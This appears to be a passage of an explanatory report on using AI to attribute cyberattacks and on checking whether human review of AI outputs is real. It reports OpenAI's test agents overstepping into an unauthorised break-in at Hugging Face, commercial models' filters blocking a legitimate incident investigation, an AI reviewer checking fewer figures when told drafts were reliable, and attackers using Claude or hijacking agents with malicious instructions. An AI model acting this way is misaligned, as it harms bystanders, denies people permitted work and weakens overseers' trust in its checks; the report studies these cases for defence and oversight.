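An ordinary classifier always names one of the groups it was trained on, so if a new group attacks the hospital, it will name the wrong group, possibly with a high score. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) describes a system that can decline to name a group. In its hardest test, 87% of the malware samples came from 60 groups the system had never seen. The system declined to name a group for 94% of these samples, and its precision on samples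 from groups it knew was 92%.

This is a real improvement, but the system still wrongly attributes 6% of samples from unfamiliar groups to a known group. Out of 1,000 samples in the same proportions, 870 would come from unfamiliar groups, and the system would wrongly attribute about 52 of them. Even if it correctly named the group behind each of the other 130 samples, about 52 of its 182 attributions, or 29%, would be false. An agency would therefore need to know what share of its cases involve new groups before it could tell how far to trust a named suspect.

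Another problem is that the labels used to train and test these systems may be wrong. Attackers rarely confess, so researchers usually treat earlier attributions as the right answers. Hussain and Petrova's labels come from a database that draws on company reports, government statements, court cases and attackers' own claims. They used only incidents that the database attributed to a single group, which made the labels clearer but removed the disputed cases, where an analyst would most want help. Saha (2024) notes in *ADAPT it!* that security companies also name and group attackers in different ways.

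A high score therefore shows agreement with past analysts, who may have been wrong. If a false flag fooled them, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct. The AI's conclusion is also harder to verify independently, because an analyst who confirms it by reading published reports on the group may be using the same reports that the AI learned from.

Groups also share tools and techniques. In the study by Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer, the system did worst on Lazarus Group and menuPass, whose wide-ranging techniques resembled those of many other groups. Commercial and open-source hacking tools make groups even harder to tell apart, because a spy agency and a criminal gang can use the same program.

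Finally, a test based on written reports leaves out much of the work, because an analyst has already separated the attack from thousands of harmless events and decided which details matter. In a live investigation, the AI or the analyst has to do that first, and any mistakes carry through to the attribution.

### How much is a clue worth?

The value of a clue depends on how often it would appear if someone else had carried out the attack. Suppose that, before examining the malware, analysts think there is a 20% chance that group A attacked the hospital. They then find a technique that appears in 80% of group A's attacks and 10% of comparable attacks by others.

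Bayes' theorem combines these figures:

P(A | clue) = P(clue | A) × P(A) / [P(clue | A) × P(A) + P(clue | not A) × P(not A)]

= (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

In a hypothetical set of 100 similar attacks, group A carried out 20, and the clue appears in 16 of those. Others carried out the remaining 80, and the clue appears in eight of those. Group A therefore carried out 16 of the 24 attacks with the clue.

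Now suppose other groups have started to imitate group A or use the same tools, so the clue appears in 40% of their attacks. The clue then appears in 32 attacks by other groups and still in 16 by group A, so the probability that group A carried out an attack containing the clue falls to 33%.

| How often the clue appears in others' attacks | Probability that group A did it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
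| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 80% | 20%, the same as before analysts found the clue |

The clue fits group A equally well in every row. If an AI reports only an "80% match", a reviewer should ask how many other groups would also match, because that number determines how strong the evidence is.

Several clues strengthen a case only if they are independent. Two independent clues like the original one would raise the probability to 94%. But if both come from one hacking tool that anyone can buy, the second adds almost nothing, and the analysts should stay near 67%. A long list of matching techniques can therefore make a case look much stronger than it is.

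Secret intelligence can be valuable because it is often harder to imitate. Suppose an agency intercepts a message about the attack, and it would obtain such a message in half of group A's attacks but only 1% of attacks by other groups. Even with widespread imitation, the message would raise the probability that group A was responsible from 33% to 96%. This calculation assumes the message is genuine, which outsiders usually cannot check.

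The starting estimate of how likely each group is to be responsible also matters. Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer improved the true group's average rank from 10.68 to 7.75 by taking into account how often each group appeared in the training data. This makes sense if those frequencies reflect who is attacking, but if they reflect which groups security companies prefer to write about, the system will tend to blame those groups.

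### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the Games' Wi-Fi, website and other systems. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer. Within days, security companies found similarities to earlier malware from North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

One similarity that looked especially convincing was a hidden record of how part of the malware had been built. It was identical to a record in malware from Lazarus Group, which the United States links to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky compared the record with the rest of the program and found that it described older development software than the program could have been built with. They concluded in March 2018 that someone had forged the record to implicate Lazarus.

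A reviewer who only confirmed the match would have approved the wrong answer, because the two records were identical. Kaspersky's researchers detected the false flag by checking whether the rest of the program was consistent with the record. Software that only scores similarity would not make that check, though a language model with access to the whole file might.

Exposing the forgery removed one piece of evidence against Lazarus but didn't identify the attacker. Andy Greenberg described in *Wired* in 2019 how Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, started with booby-trapped documents, apparently aimed at Olympic targets, rather than with the malware's code. Matonis traced the documents to a network of servers, and then to a web address that the FBI had connected to the 2016 hacking of American election boards. In Diamond Model terms, he relied on infrastructure when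 the evidence about capabilities had become untrustworthy.

In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. Russia has denied involvement. Researchers had exposed the false flag within weeks of the attack, but the public charges against named people came more than two and a half years after it.

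Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution, though the process remains tedious. The Olympic Destroyer attack supports both points. It also shows why getting a first answer quickly from an AI matters less than it seems, since the first plausible answer, North Korea, was wrong.

### When an AI agent runs the attack

Analysts have traditionally learned a lot from human attackers' habits, such as logging in during office hours, misspelling words in a foreign language and returning to favourite tools. An AI agent can work all night, write fluently in many languages and use whatever tools its operator provides. If rival groups use the same model, their attacks may look alike.

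In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated networks. They gave AI agents public profiles of five well-known groups. In successful attacks, most of the techniques the agents used appeared in the assigned group's profile. The paper concludes that technique-based attribution is collapsing, but this goes further than its evidence, because many groups share those techniques and the researchers did not ask experienced analysts to tell the agents from the real groups. Several of the researchers also work for a company that develops security AI. Still, the result is a good reason to give less weight to techniques alone. In the hospital example, this result would move the analysts from the 10% row of the table towards the 40% row.

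An AI-run attack can also look ordinary in a list of techniques. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. One belonged to an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, that used Claude to carry out much of its work. The campaign received the highest possible risk score, but its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk attackers. Its most distinctive feature was an AI agent that decided what to try next and linked the steps together. MITRE ATT&CK has no category for this, so a classifier given only ATT&CK techniques would miss it.

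AI-run attacks still leave evidence about the people behind them, because someone has to choose the victims, pay for servers and decide what to do with stolen data. In the GTG-1002 campaign, a person directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' machine.

The way an operator instructs and equips an agent may also become recognisable. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated attackers who tried to hijack one organisation's AI agents with malicious instructions. The agents belonged to separate teams and shared no memory, so each encountered only part of the campaign. The researchers' software used the sequence of tools in each session and the wording of the prompts to score how likely two sessions were to come from the same attacker. It gave a pair from the same campaign a higher score than an unrelated pair about 82% of the time. Including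 timing did not improve the results in this test. The method can link attacks to one another without identifying who carried them out.

AI companies may become important sources of evidence. When an attacker uses a hosted model, the company can see the attacker's instructions, account details and times of use, which the victim never sees. Anthropic could describe how GTG-1002 divided work between people and AI because the attackers used Anthropic's own service. But outsiders can't check such records unless the company shares them, and an attacker who runs a downloadable model on their own computers leaves no records with a provider.

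## Who has to verify a cyber attribution before a government acts on it?

In the United States, intelligence analysts judge who carried out a cyberattack, and more senior officials decide how to respond. Published rules make the analysts responsible for conclusions they reach with AI and allow them to reject its findings. The main published rules don't expressly require anyone to check each AI finding before the government acts on it, though classified rules may be stricter.

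The human oversight rules described earlier mostly don't apply to cyber attribution. The EU AI Act exempts national security, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber operations. U.S. law requires the Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, to set policies on AI and review them every year, so the practical duties are in the director's own directives.

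### What American analysts must do

Under ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), intelligence staff remain "responsible and accountable" for the analysis and decisions they derive from AI. They must be able to review, challenge and reject its findings when appropriate. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or security prevents it. In attribution, this notice could help an official avoid counting one finding as two when two agencies name the same group because they used the same AI match.

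However, the power to reject a finding is weaker than a duty to check it. Most of the directive also doesn't cover free public AI tools that analysts use on the same terms as everyone else. It is unclear how much of the directive still applies, because its minimum safeguards come from the Biden-era memorandum and framework that President Trump rescinded in June 2026.

In its ethics principles, the Intelligence Community commits to using human judgement to temper what technology recommends, especially when an action could deprive people of their constitutional rights. That emphasis offers little protection to a foreign government falsely accused of a cyber attack.

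An older directive is more useful. ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015) doesn't mention AI, but it applies to an intelligence report whatever tools the analyst used. In the hospital example from the previous section, the analysts would have to:

- describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, including any risk of deception, so an AI match would need an explanation of how reliable such matches are
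- separate evidence from assumptions ("the malware contacted this server" is evidence, while "only group A uses this server" may be an assumption)
- assess plausible alternatives, such as a false flag or a group nobody has seen before
- bring significant disagreements between agencies to the reader's attention.

The directive also assigns probability ranges to ordinary words. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. In the hospital example, group A's guilt would be "likely" (67%) based on the rare technique, "unlikely" (33%) once other groups imitated it and "almost certain" (96%) with the intercepted message.

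A confidence level, unlike a likelihood, describes how good the basis for a judgement is. The directive forbids analysts to combine the two in one sentence. They could write that group A very likely carried out the attack, then say in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on a single informant. The directive doesn't define low, moderate or high confidence, so two agencies can mean different things by the same term.

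Agencies must regularly evaluate their reports against these standards, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. But the directive doesn't require agencies to evaluate a report before releasing it. It also excludes purely law-enforcement information, so it may not cover parts of a criminal investigation into a cyberattack.

### What international law adds

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. One is that a state dealing with a cyber incident should consider all relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. The group's report adds that accusations that a state has committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". Neither provision specifies how much evidence is enough or who must examine it. American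 and British government lawyers have argued that international law doesn't oblige a state to publish its evidence.

The norm on relevant information is still a reasonable test for AI. A program that only compares code cannot meet it on its own, and in the Olympic Destroyer attack the code pointed to the wrong country.

The law of state responsibility is stricter about what a government has to show. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as a military intelligence unit. It is responsible for the acts of private hackers in fewer circumstances, mainly if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control strictly in 1986, when it held that American funding, training and arming of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. A government that merely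 tolerates a ransomware gang is therefore not responsible for the gang's attacks, though it may be breaching other duties.

Each step towards that conclusion adds uncertainty. Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that group A attacked the hospital, a 90% chance that the group's usual members were behind the attack if it did, and a 90% chance that a government directed them if both are true. Each judgement is "very likely" in ICD 203's terms, but the probability that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%, which is only "likely". AI mostly helps with the first judgement.

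A wronged state may take *countermeasures*, which are responses short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. If it takes them against the wrong state, it breaks the law itself. An AI's mistaken match would probably be no better an excuse than an analyst's.

The International Court of Justice has demanded strong evidence to justify armed force. In 1988, a mine damaged the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Its main evidence that Iran had laid the mine was that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. In 2003, the Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim of self-defence. A match between two pieces of malware is similar evidence and is easier to fake.

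### From a judgement to a response

The table shows who authorises the main responses in the United States and what they have to prove.

| Response | Who authorises it | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | The White House, a department or an agency such as the FBI | No general legal standard |
| Criminal charges | A grand jury; its foreperson and a prosecutor sign | Probable cause to charge, proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
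| Sanctions | The Treasury, in consultation with the State and Justice departments | If challenged in court, usually substantial evidence and a decision that isn't arbitrary |
| Cyber counter-operation | The president, the defense secretary or a commander with delegated authority | No public standard |

The strictest standard applies to convictions, but prosecutors seldom have to meet it because foreign intelligence officers rarely appear in an American court. The most dangerous response in the table has no public standard. A 2018 law lets the president and defense secretary authorise operations against an ongoing campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. They must first determine that one of those governments is conducting the campaign, but the law doesn't specify how sure they must be.

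EU sanctions need the unanimous agreement of member governments. If someone under sanctions sues, EU judges check whether the decision has a sufficiently solid factual basis. The accused can therefore challenge the evidence, but usually only after the sanctions have taken effect.

A judgement can also be stated with more certainty as it moves up the hierarchy. In February 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible" for NotPetya, malware that had spread around the world the previous year. The minister who made the accusation said that the government judged Russia responsible, without the "almost". This is understandable, because a minister has to take a position. But if an AI's score becomes an analyst's "very likely" and then a minister's plain statement, the public can't tell which step removed the doubt.

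The officials in the table normally work from a summary. They can ask about false flags or whether two agencies used the same data, but few could examine the malware themselves. Analysts therefore have to verify the attribution earlier, by opening the original files and looking for evidence that the AI didn't use.

### Why blocking needs less proof than retaliation

Defenders often can't wait for an attribution. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and went from running code in one small part of its systems to controlling several clusters of computers in less than 13 hours. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles this account from the two companies' disclosures. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Even that may be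 too slow to stop the first theft of a password, so some defences have to act automatically while a person watches.

This is less risky than it sounds, because blocking traffic doesn't require anyone to know who sent it. Suppose a response prevents harm B if the belief behind it is right, and causes harm C if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the belief is right, responding does more good than harm on average when:

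p > C / (B + C)

The ratios below are invented, but they show how quickly the threshold rises.

| Response | What has to be true | Harm if wrong, compared with harm prevented if right | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a server's traffic for an hour | The traffic is malicious | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Freeze a cryptocurrency wallet | It holds stolen money | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Disable a foreign server | The attackers control it and nobody else depends on it | 4 to 1 | 80% |
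| Retaliate against a government | That government directed the attack | 19 to 1 | 95% |

A block can also do serious harm, for instance if a hospital cuts off a server that its ambulances use, but someone can usually lift the block within minutes.

Automatic counterattacks are much harder to justify. OpenAI's agents staged their attack on Hugging Face from an insecure app they had found on a commercial cloud service. A program that struck back at the apparent source could have hit a bystander.

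Fast defence could also distort a later attribution. Security software may attach a group's name to an alert to choose suitable defences. That purpose requires little proof, but the name may reach an official days later as if analysts had established that the group was responsible.

### Three attributions compared

In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. In October 2026, the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

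| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time until a public attribution** | About two months after Anthropic detected it | Five days after Hugging Face disclosed it | Two days after the theft, for the FBI |
| **Main evidence made public** | A description of the attackers' methods | A 23-page report and a timeline | A list of cryptocurrency addresses |
| **Reported use of AI in the investigation** | Claude analysed the data | AI detected the intrusion and reconstructed it | None reported for the FBI |
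| **Main role of people** | Anthropic's threat analysts drew the conclusion | Staff at the two companies compared what they knew | Federal investigators drew the conclusion |

Anthropic said it was highly confident that the group worked for China. According to its report, the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude for 80–90% of the work. Anthropic's threat analysts also used Claude extensively to examine the data, but the company didn't say whether Claude helped link the group to China.

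Critics complained that the report contained no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Some also doubted that the attackers had got Claude to do so much work on its own. Dan Tentler, a security executive, found it hard to believe that hackers could get results from these models that nobody else could.

The criticism about missing evidence seems right. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold account records, but outsiders had to trust a company that also sells AI for cyber defence. Before acting on the report, a government would need to compare those records with the victims' own logs.

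AI did much of the investigative work at Hugging Face, and did it well. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how language models picked out the attack from routine security data. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, separated real damage from decoys and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers.

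None of this revealed who was responsible. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. The company suggested that it was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable model without restrictions. It had not publicly attributed the attack by 20 July, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

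OpenAI realised that it was the source of the attack through a routine request, as Willison recounts. It had been investigating a break-in by agents on its own network, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement the next day, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026). The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both of which OpenAI was testing. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as seeing "no malicious intent". OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's longer report, according to Fortune (2026).

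An analyst who considered only spies and criminals would have missed this explanation, even after reconstructing the attack perfectly. If a government had retaliated against a foreign rival that weekend, it would have punished the wrong country for an American company's accident. OpenAI's confession made the attribution unusually credible, since the company had every reason to prefer another culprit.

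The Binance theft was attributed much faster. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, published *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026), which is dated the day of the theft and attributes it to TraderTraitor, a group that the United States links to North Korea. The FBI named the same group two days later, and by then several outside experts had seen the hallmarks of a North Korean attack, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026).

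Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, quotes a sentence in which the FBI states without qualification that North Korea "was responsible". The FBI worked with the Secret Service and the criminal investigators of the US tax authority. Agreement between the FBI, TRM and other experts is reassuring, but less so if they all relied on the same public transaction records and earlier attributions.

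Efforts to freeze the stolen funds didn't have to wait for anyone to establish that North Korea was guilty. According to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, the Secret Service said it began working with the industry within minutes to freeze funds, and blockchain security experts estimated that about $3 billion had been frozen by 2 November. The thieves' software was sending money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, so a one-off check of each wallet would have been useless. A founder of the tracing company Elliptic thought that people were supervising the automated transfers and that these probably weren't the work of an AI agent.

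Exchanges can use the FBI's list of addresses to block the money, but the list alone doesn't prove who controls the wallets. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, so anyone who follows the later transfers may be watching the launderers rather than the hackers. Binance's account of the break-in was also still changing when the FBI made its accusation. The company had first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop, then found further points of entry, and said that the attackers had destroyed some of their tools and traces.

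## How can anyone tell whether a human review was real?

A signature doesn't show whether the signer spent an hour comparing a draft with the evidence or never opened the file, so anyone who wants to enforce a review requirement needs other evidence of what the reviewer did. Institutions can look at activity logs, time spent, how often reviewers override the AI and the reasons they write down. They can also have a second person redo the work, or insert known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Inserted errors give the best evidence, but none of the court, military or intelligence rules described earlier requires them.

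### Should institutions have to prove that review works?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies depend on people being able to do this, but Green concludes from the evidence that people mostly can't. Because the policies appear to deal with the risk, they also make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool. When the tool does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

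In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court required judges to give independent reasons for a sentence. This made the secret risk score easier to defend but no more accurate. Green also discusses a case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives did make mistakes, but blaming them drew attention away from the decision to use the software.

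Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after democratic public review and approval. For a sentencing tool, the evidence might come from a randomised trial like the one in Dane County.

This would probably expose many weak arrangements before they did harm, but there are serious objections. Some reviewers do catch errors, as the lung pathologists described earlier did, so the claim that people can't oversee AI is too broad. A strict burden of proof could also protect a bad existing process. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that EU technology law tends to trust people because their flaws are familiar, and may overlook improvements from well-designed automation. An agency should therefore also measure how well people do the job without AI.

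Some aims of human review are hard to test. An experiment can measure whether judges notice an invented citation, but not whether they show the right amount of mercy, because people disagree about what that is. Public approval also works poorly for secret targeting software, because an enemy could exploit any weakness the review revealed. Legislators with security clearance could examine the software instead, though voters would have to trust their judgement. These difficulties are reasons to adapt the proof to the reviewer's role, but they don't make a signature good evidence that someone checked.

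### What everyday records show

An activity log records what a reviewer opened, clicked and changed. A complete log can disprove an officer's claim to have checked the latest satellite image by showing that the officer never opened it. But a log full of activity is weak evidence that the reviewer was careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The programmers found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases.

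Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish these successes from the failures. Programmers spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they missed it (about 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who rewarded visible activity might have rewarded programmers who missed the defect.

Asking reviewers whether they checked properly doesn't solve the problem either, because they can sincerely vouch for work that is wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where the programmers missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

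The time a reviewer spends is better evidence that a review wasn't real than that it was. Nobody can compare a 40-page ruling with its case file in 90 seconds. The programmers took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but part of that difference may be the time they needed to fix the code. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a file open without reading it.

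*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the typical review time with the time available, and tracking how many items are waiting. These figures can show that an institution never gave its reviewers enough time for a real review. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green raised the same concern about tight schedules and large caseloads.

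Override rates are informative only alongside the AI's error rate. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a batch of 200 outputs should contain about ten errors, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 25,000. A reviewer who approved all 200 almost certainly missed some errors. If the error rate is 1% and the batch is 50, however, there is a 60% chance that there were no errors to catch.

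A higher override rate doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct answers. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, this reviewer overrides 10.5% of its answers. Someone could match that rate by rejecting answers at random without reading them. On yes-or-no questions, the first reviewer would leave 8.5% of the answers wrong and the random one 18.4%.

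*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking closely at individual cases as well as figures such as override rates. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also suggests examining whether reviewers could change outcomes. If a commander routinely reinstates the targets that analysts reject, the analysts' override rate may look acceptable even though their review has no effect.

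Requiring written reasons makes careless approval harder if reviewers must explain why they agree with the AI as well as why they disagree. If only overrides need a reason, reviewers can finish faster by approving. The reason should cite something outside the AI's output that an auditor can look up, such as a page of a deposition or the date of a satellite image. Even then, reviewers can come up with a plausible reason after they have decided, and a chatbot can write one in seconds.

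A provisional answer, recorded before the reviewer sees the AI's, is harder to fake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests measuring how many decisions have such a record and how often the reviewer and the AI disagree. If reviewers initially disagree with the AI in 15% of cases but nearly always adopt its answer, either the AI is much better than they are or they are giving in too easily. An auditor can find out which by working out the right answer in a sample of those cases.

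### What Oregon's review records prove

Oregon's June 2026 guidance on human review allows agencies to keep little record of their reviews. Each agency must specify what reviewers have to check, who may review and who gives final approval. But the guidance calls for a review log only "if deemed appropriate", and for a way of auditing that log only "if deemed necessary".

Suppose an agency uses AI to draft a letter about a licence fee, and the draft gives the fee as $900 instead of $90. An employee approves the letter by closing a ticket, which records who approved it and when. If the agency also keeps a log, the log identifies the content the employee reviewed. Neither record shows whether the employee checked the amount against the official fee list, although the guidance tells reviewers to check amounts.

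Asking reviewers to vouch for the output, as the guidance does, adds little, because the confident programmers who missed the defects could probably have vouched for their work too. A reviewer's word may be enough for a routine letter, because a recipient charged ten times the correct fee is likely to notice and complain.

The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) call for plans for testing, monitoring and handling incidents, but the detailed specifications were still in development in June. The testing plan covers the AI's accuracy, fairness and security, but does not explicitly include the reviewer's performance. If a tool has a public audience, the agency must publish the points at which people review its output, so residents can see where a review is supposed to happen but not how well it works.

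The rules are also narrow. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) covers generative and agentic AI in most executive agencies. It doesn't apply to the courts or to conventional statistical tools, so a simple risk score for bail hearings would be exempt for both reasons.

### A second reviewer who starts from scratch

In a blind second review, another person decides the case without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. An auditor can then examine the cases where the two reviewers disagree, and use the overlap between their findings to estimate roughly how much both missed.

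Suppose two people separately check a long AI draft. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second person found half of the errors that the first person found. If the two worked independently, the second person probably found about half of all the errors, so the draft contains about 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about four that nobody noticed.

That estimate is too low if the same errors are hard for everyone to spot. It is also unclear whether a second person helps with rare errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it didn't.

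Repeating every review would be expensive, so most institutions could repeat only a random sample. The sample has to include approvals, since those contain the missed errors. It should also include outputs that the software never sent to a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and even an excellent reviewer can't catch an error in an output they never see.

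### Inserting known errors

Airports already test baggage screeners with software that adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted images.

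However, screeners who rated a sample of the images thought 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In interviews, some said the images showed guns where no terrorist would hide one. If screeners can recognise a test, the 88% may overstate how many real weapons they would find. A court or targeting centre would face the same problem if its inserted errors looked different from those its AI makes.

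Inserted errors can also make people better at reviewing. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare letter among similar shapes, and the students missed it less often when the task included extra examples with feedback. The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the inserted ones. A court that inserts only invented citations may therefore get reviewers who are good at finding invented citations but not most other errors.

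Frequent tests probably work better than an annual one. In the programming experiment, people fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 where one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a warning's effect may wear off very quickly.

Now suppose a court inserts 50 errors into AI-written drafts over several months, and a reviewer catches 30 of them. The detection rate is 60%, but luck affects any sample of this size. A standard approximation for the 95% interval, where p is the detection rate and n is the number of inserted errors, is:

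p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

= 0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.6 ± 0.14

The reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. A colleague who caught 36 of the 50 inserted errors might be no better. With 200 inserted errors and the same observed detection rate, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

The court also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Suppose this reviewer wrongly changes 5% of correct answers. By the earlier break-even formula for yes-or-no questions, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than 7.7% of the time. That threshold rises to 9.8% if the true detection rate is 46%, and falls to 6.3% if it is 74%. If the AI is wrong 8% of the time, the court can't tell from the audit whether the review does more good than harm.

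The overall rate may also hide a serious weakness:

| Type of error | Inserted | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| Important evidence left out | 25 | 6 | 24% |
| All errors | 50 | 30 | 60% |

If four-fifths of the AI's real errors are omissions, this reviewer would catch only about 38% of them.

The test must not cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A court could use software that blocks test drafts from the public docket, and a targeting centre could use a copy of its system that can't send orders. Reviewers can know that tests take place, as long as they can't tell which files are tests.

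### When AI checks AI

An AI checker is most useful when it verifies facts, for example by looking up every citation in a legal database. A second chatbot's opinion is much weaker evidence, because both chatbots may have learned from the same texts. *Beyond accuracy* compared several configurations from one model family and cautions that their agreement is not independent evidence.

Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, their answer has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If they share half their errors, that chance rises to 5.6%. If they make all the same errors, it is 10%, the same as for one model alone.

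Even an AI with access to the right evidence may not use it. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked briefs that another AI had drafted from companies' financial filings. When the prompt put the drafter's error rate at a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This was a small experiment on one model, but a court could cause the same problem by telling its AI checker to expect excellent drafts.

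AI checkers are easier to audit than people. A court could test one on 2,000 inserted errors in an afternoon. If the checker caught 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would extend about two percentage points either way. The court could also log every source the checker opened.

Good results can still tempt an institution to stop checking too soon. According to Lijo, if auditors find no errors in k drafts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/k, at 95% confidence. A court would therefore need about 300 consecutive clean drafts of the same kind of work to show that fewer than 1% of such drafts contain an error.

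AI could also help audit human reviewers. Software could compare each signed ruling with its case file and flag any party named in only one. That would probably have caught the false plaintiffs in Mississippi. But staff might then treat an unflagged ruling as if somebody had checked it, as some military staff reportedly did with Maven.

### Who can act on the evidence

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between people who correct individual outputs, people who monitor a system over time, and people who enforce the rules. The courts, national defence and cyber attribution all have potential enforcers, but these enforcers differ in what they can see and do.

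| | Court rulings | National defence | Cyber attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce | Appeal courts and judicial disciplinary bodies | Commanders, weapons reviewers and legislatures | Intelligence overseers; outside analysts can apply pressure |
| What they can see | The ruling and case file, but rarely the drafts | Targeting records, if they have clearance and the military shares them | Secret evidence for overseers, published traces for outsiders |
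| What they can do | Overturn a ruling or discipline a judge | Discipline staff, refuse approval, or change laws and budgets | Demand corrections, or publish a competing analysis |
| Main weakness | Someone has to notice the error and challenge it | Those with the best access may also want faster strikes | Few people can see all the evidence |

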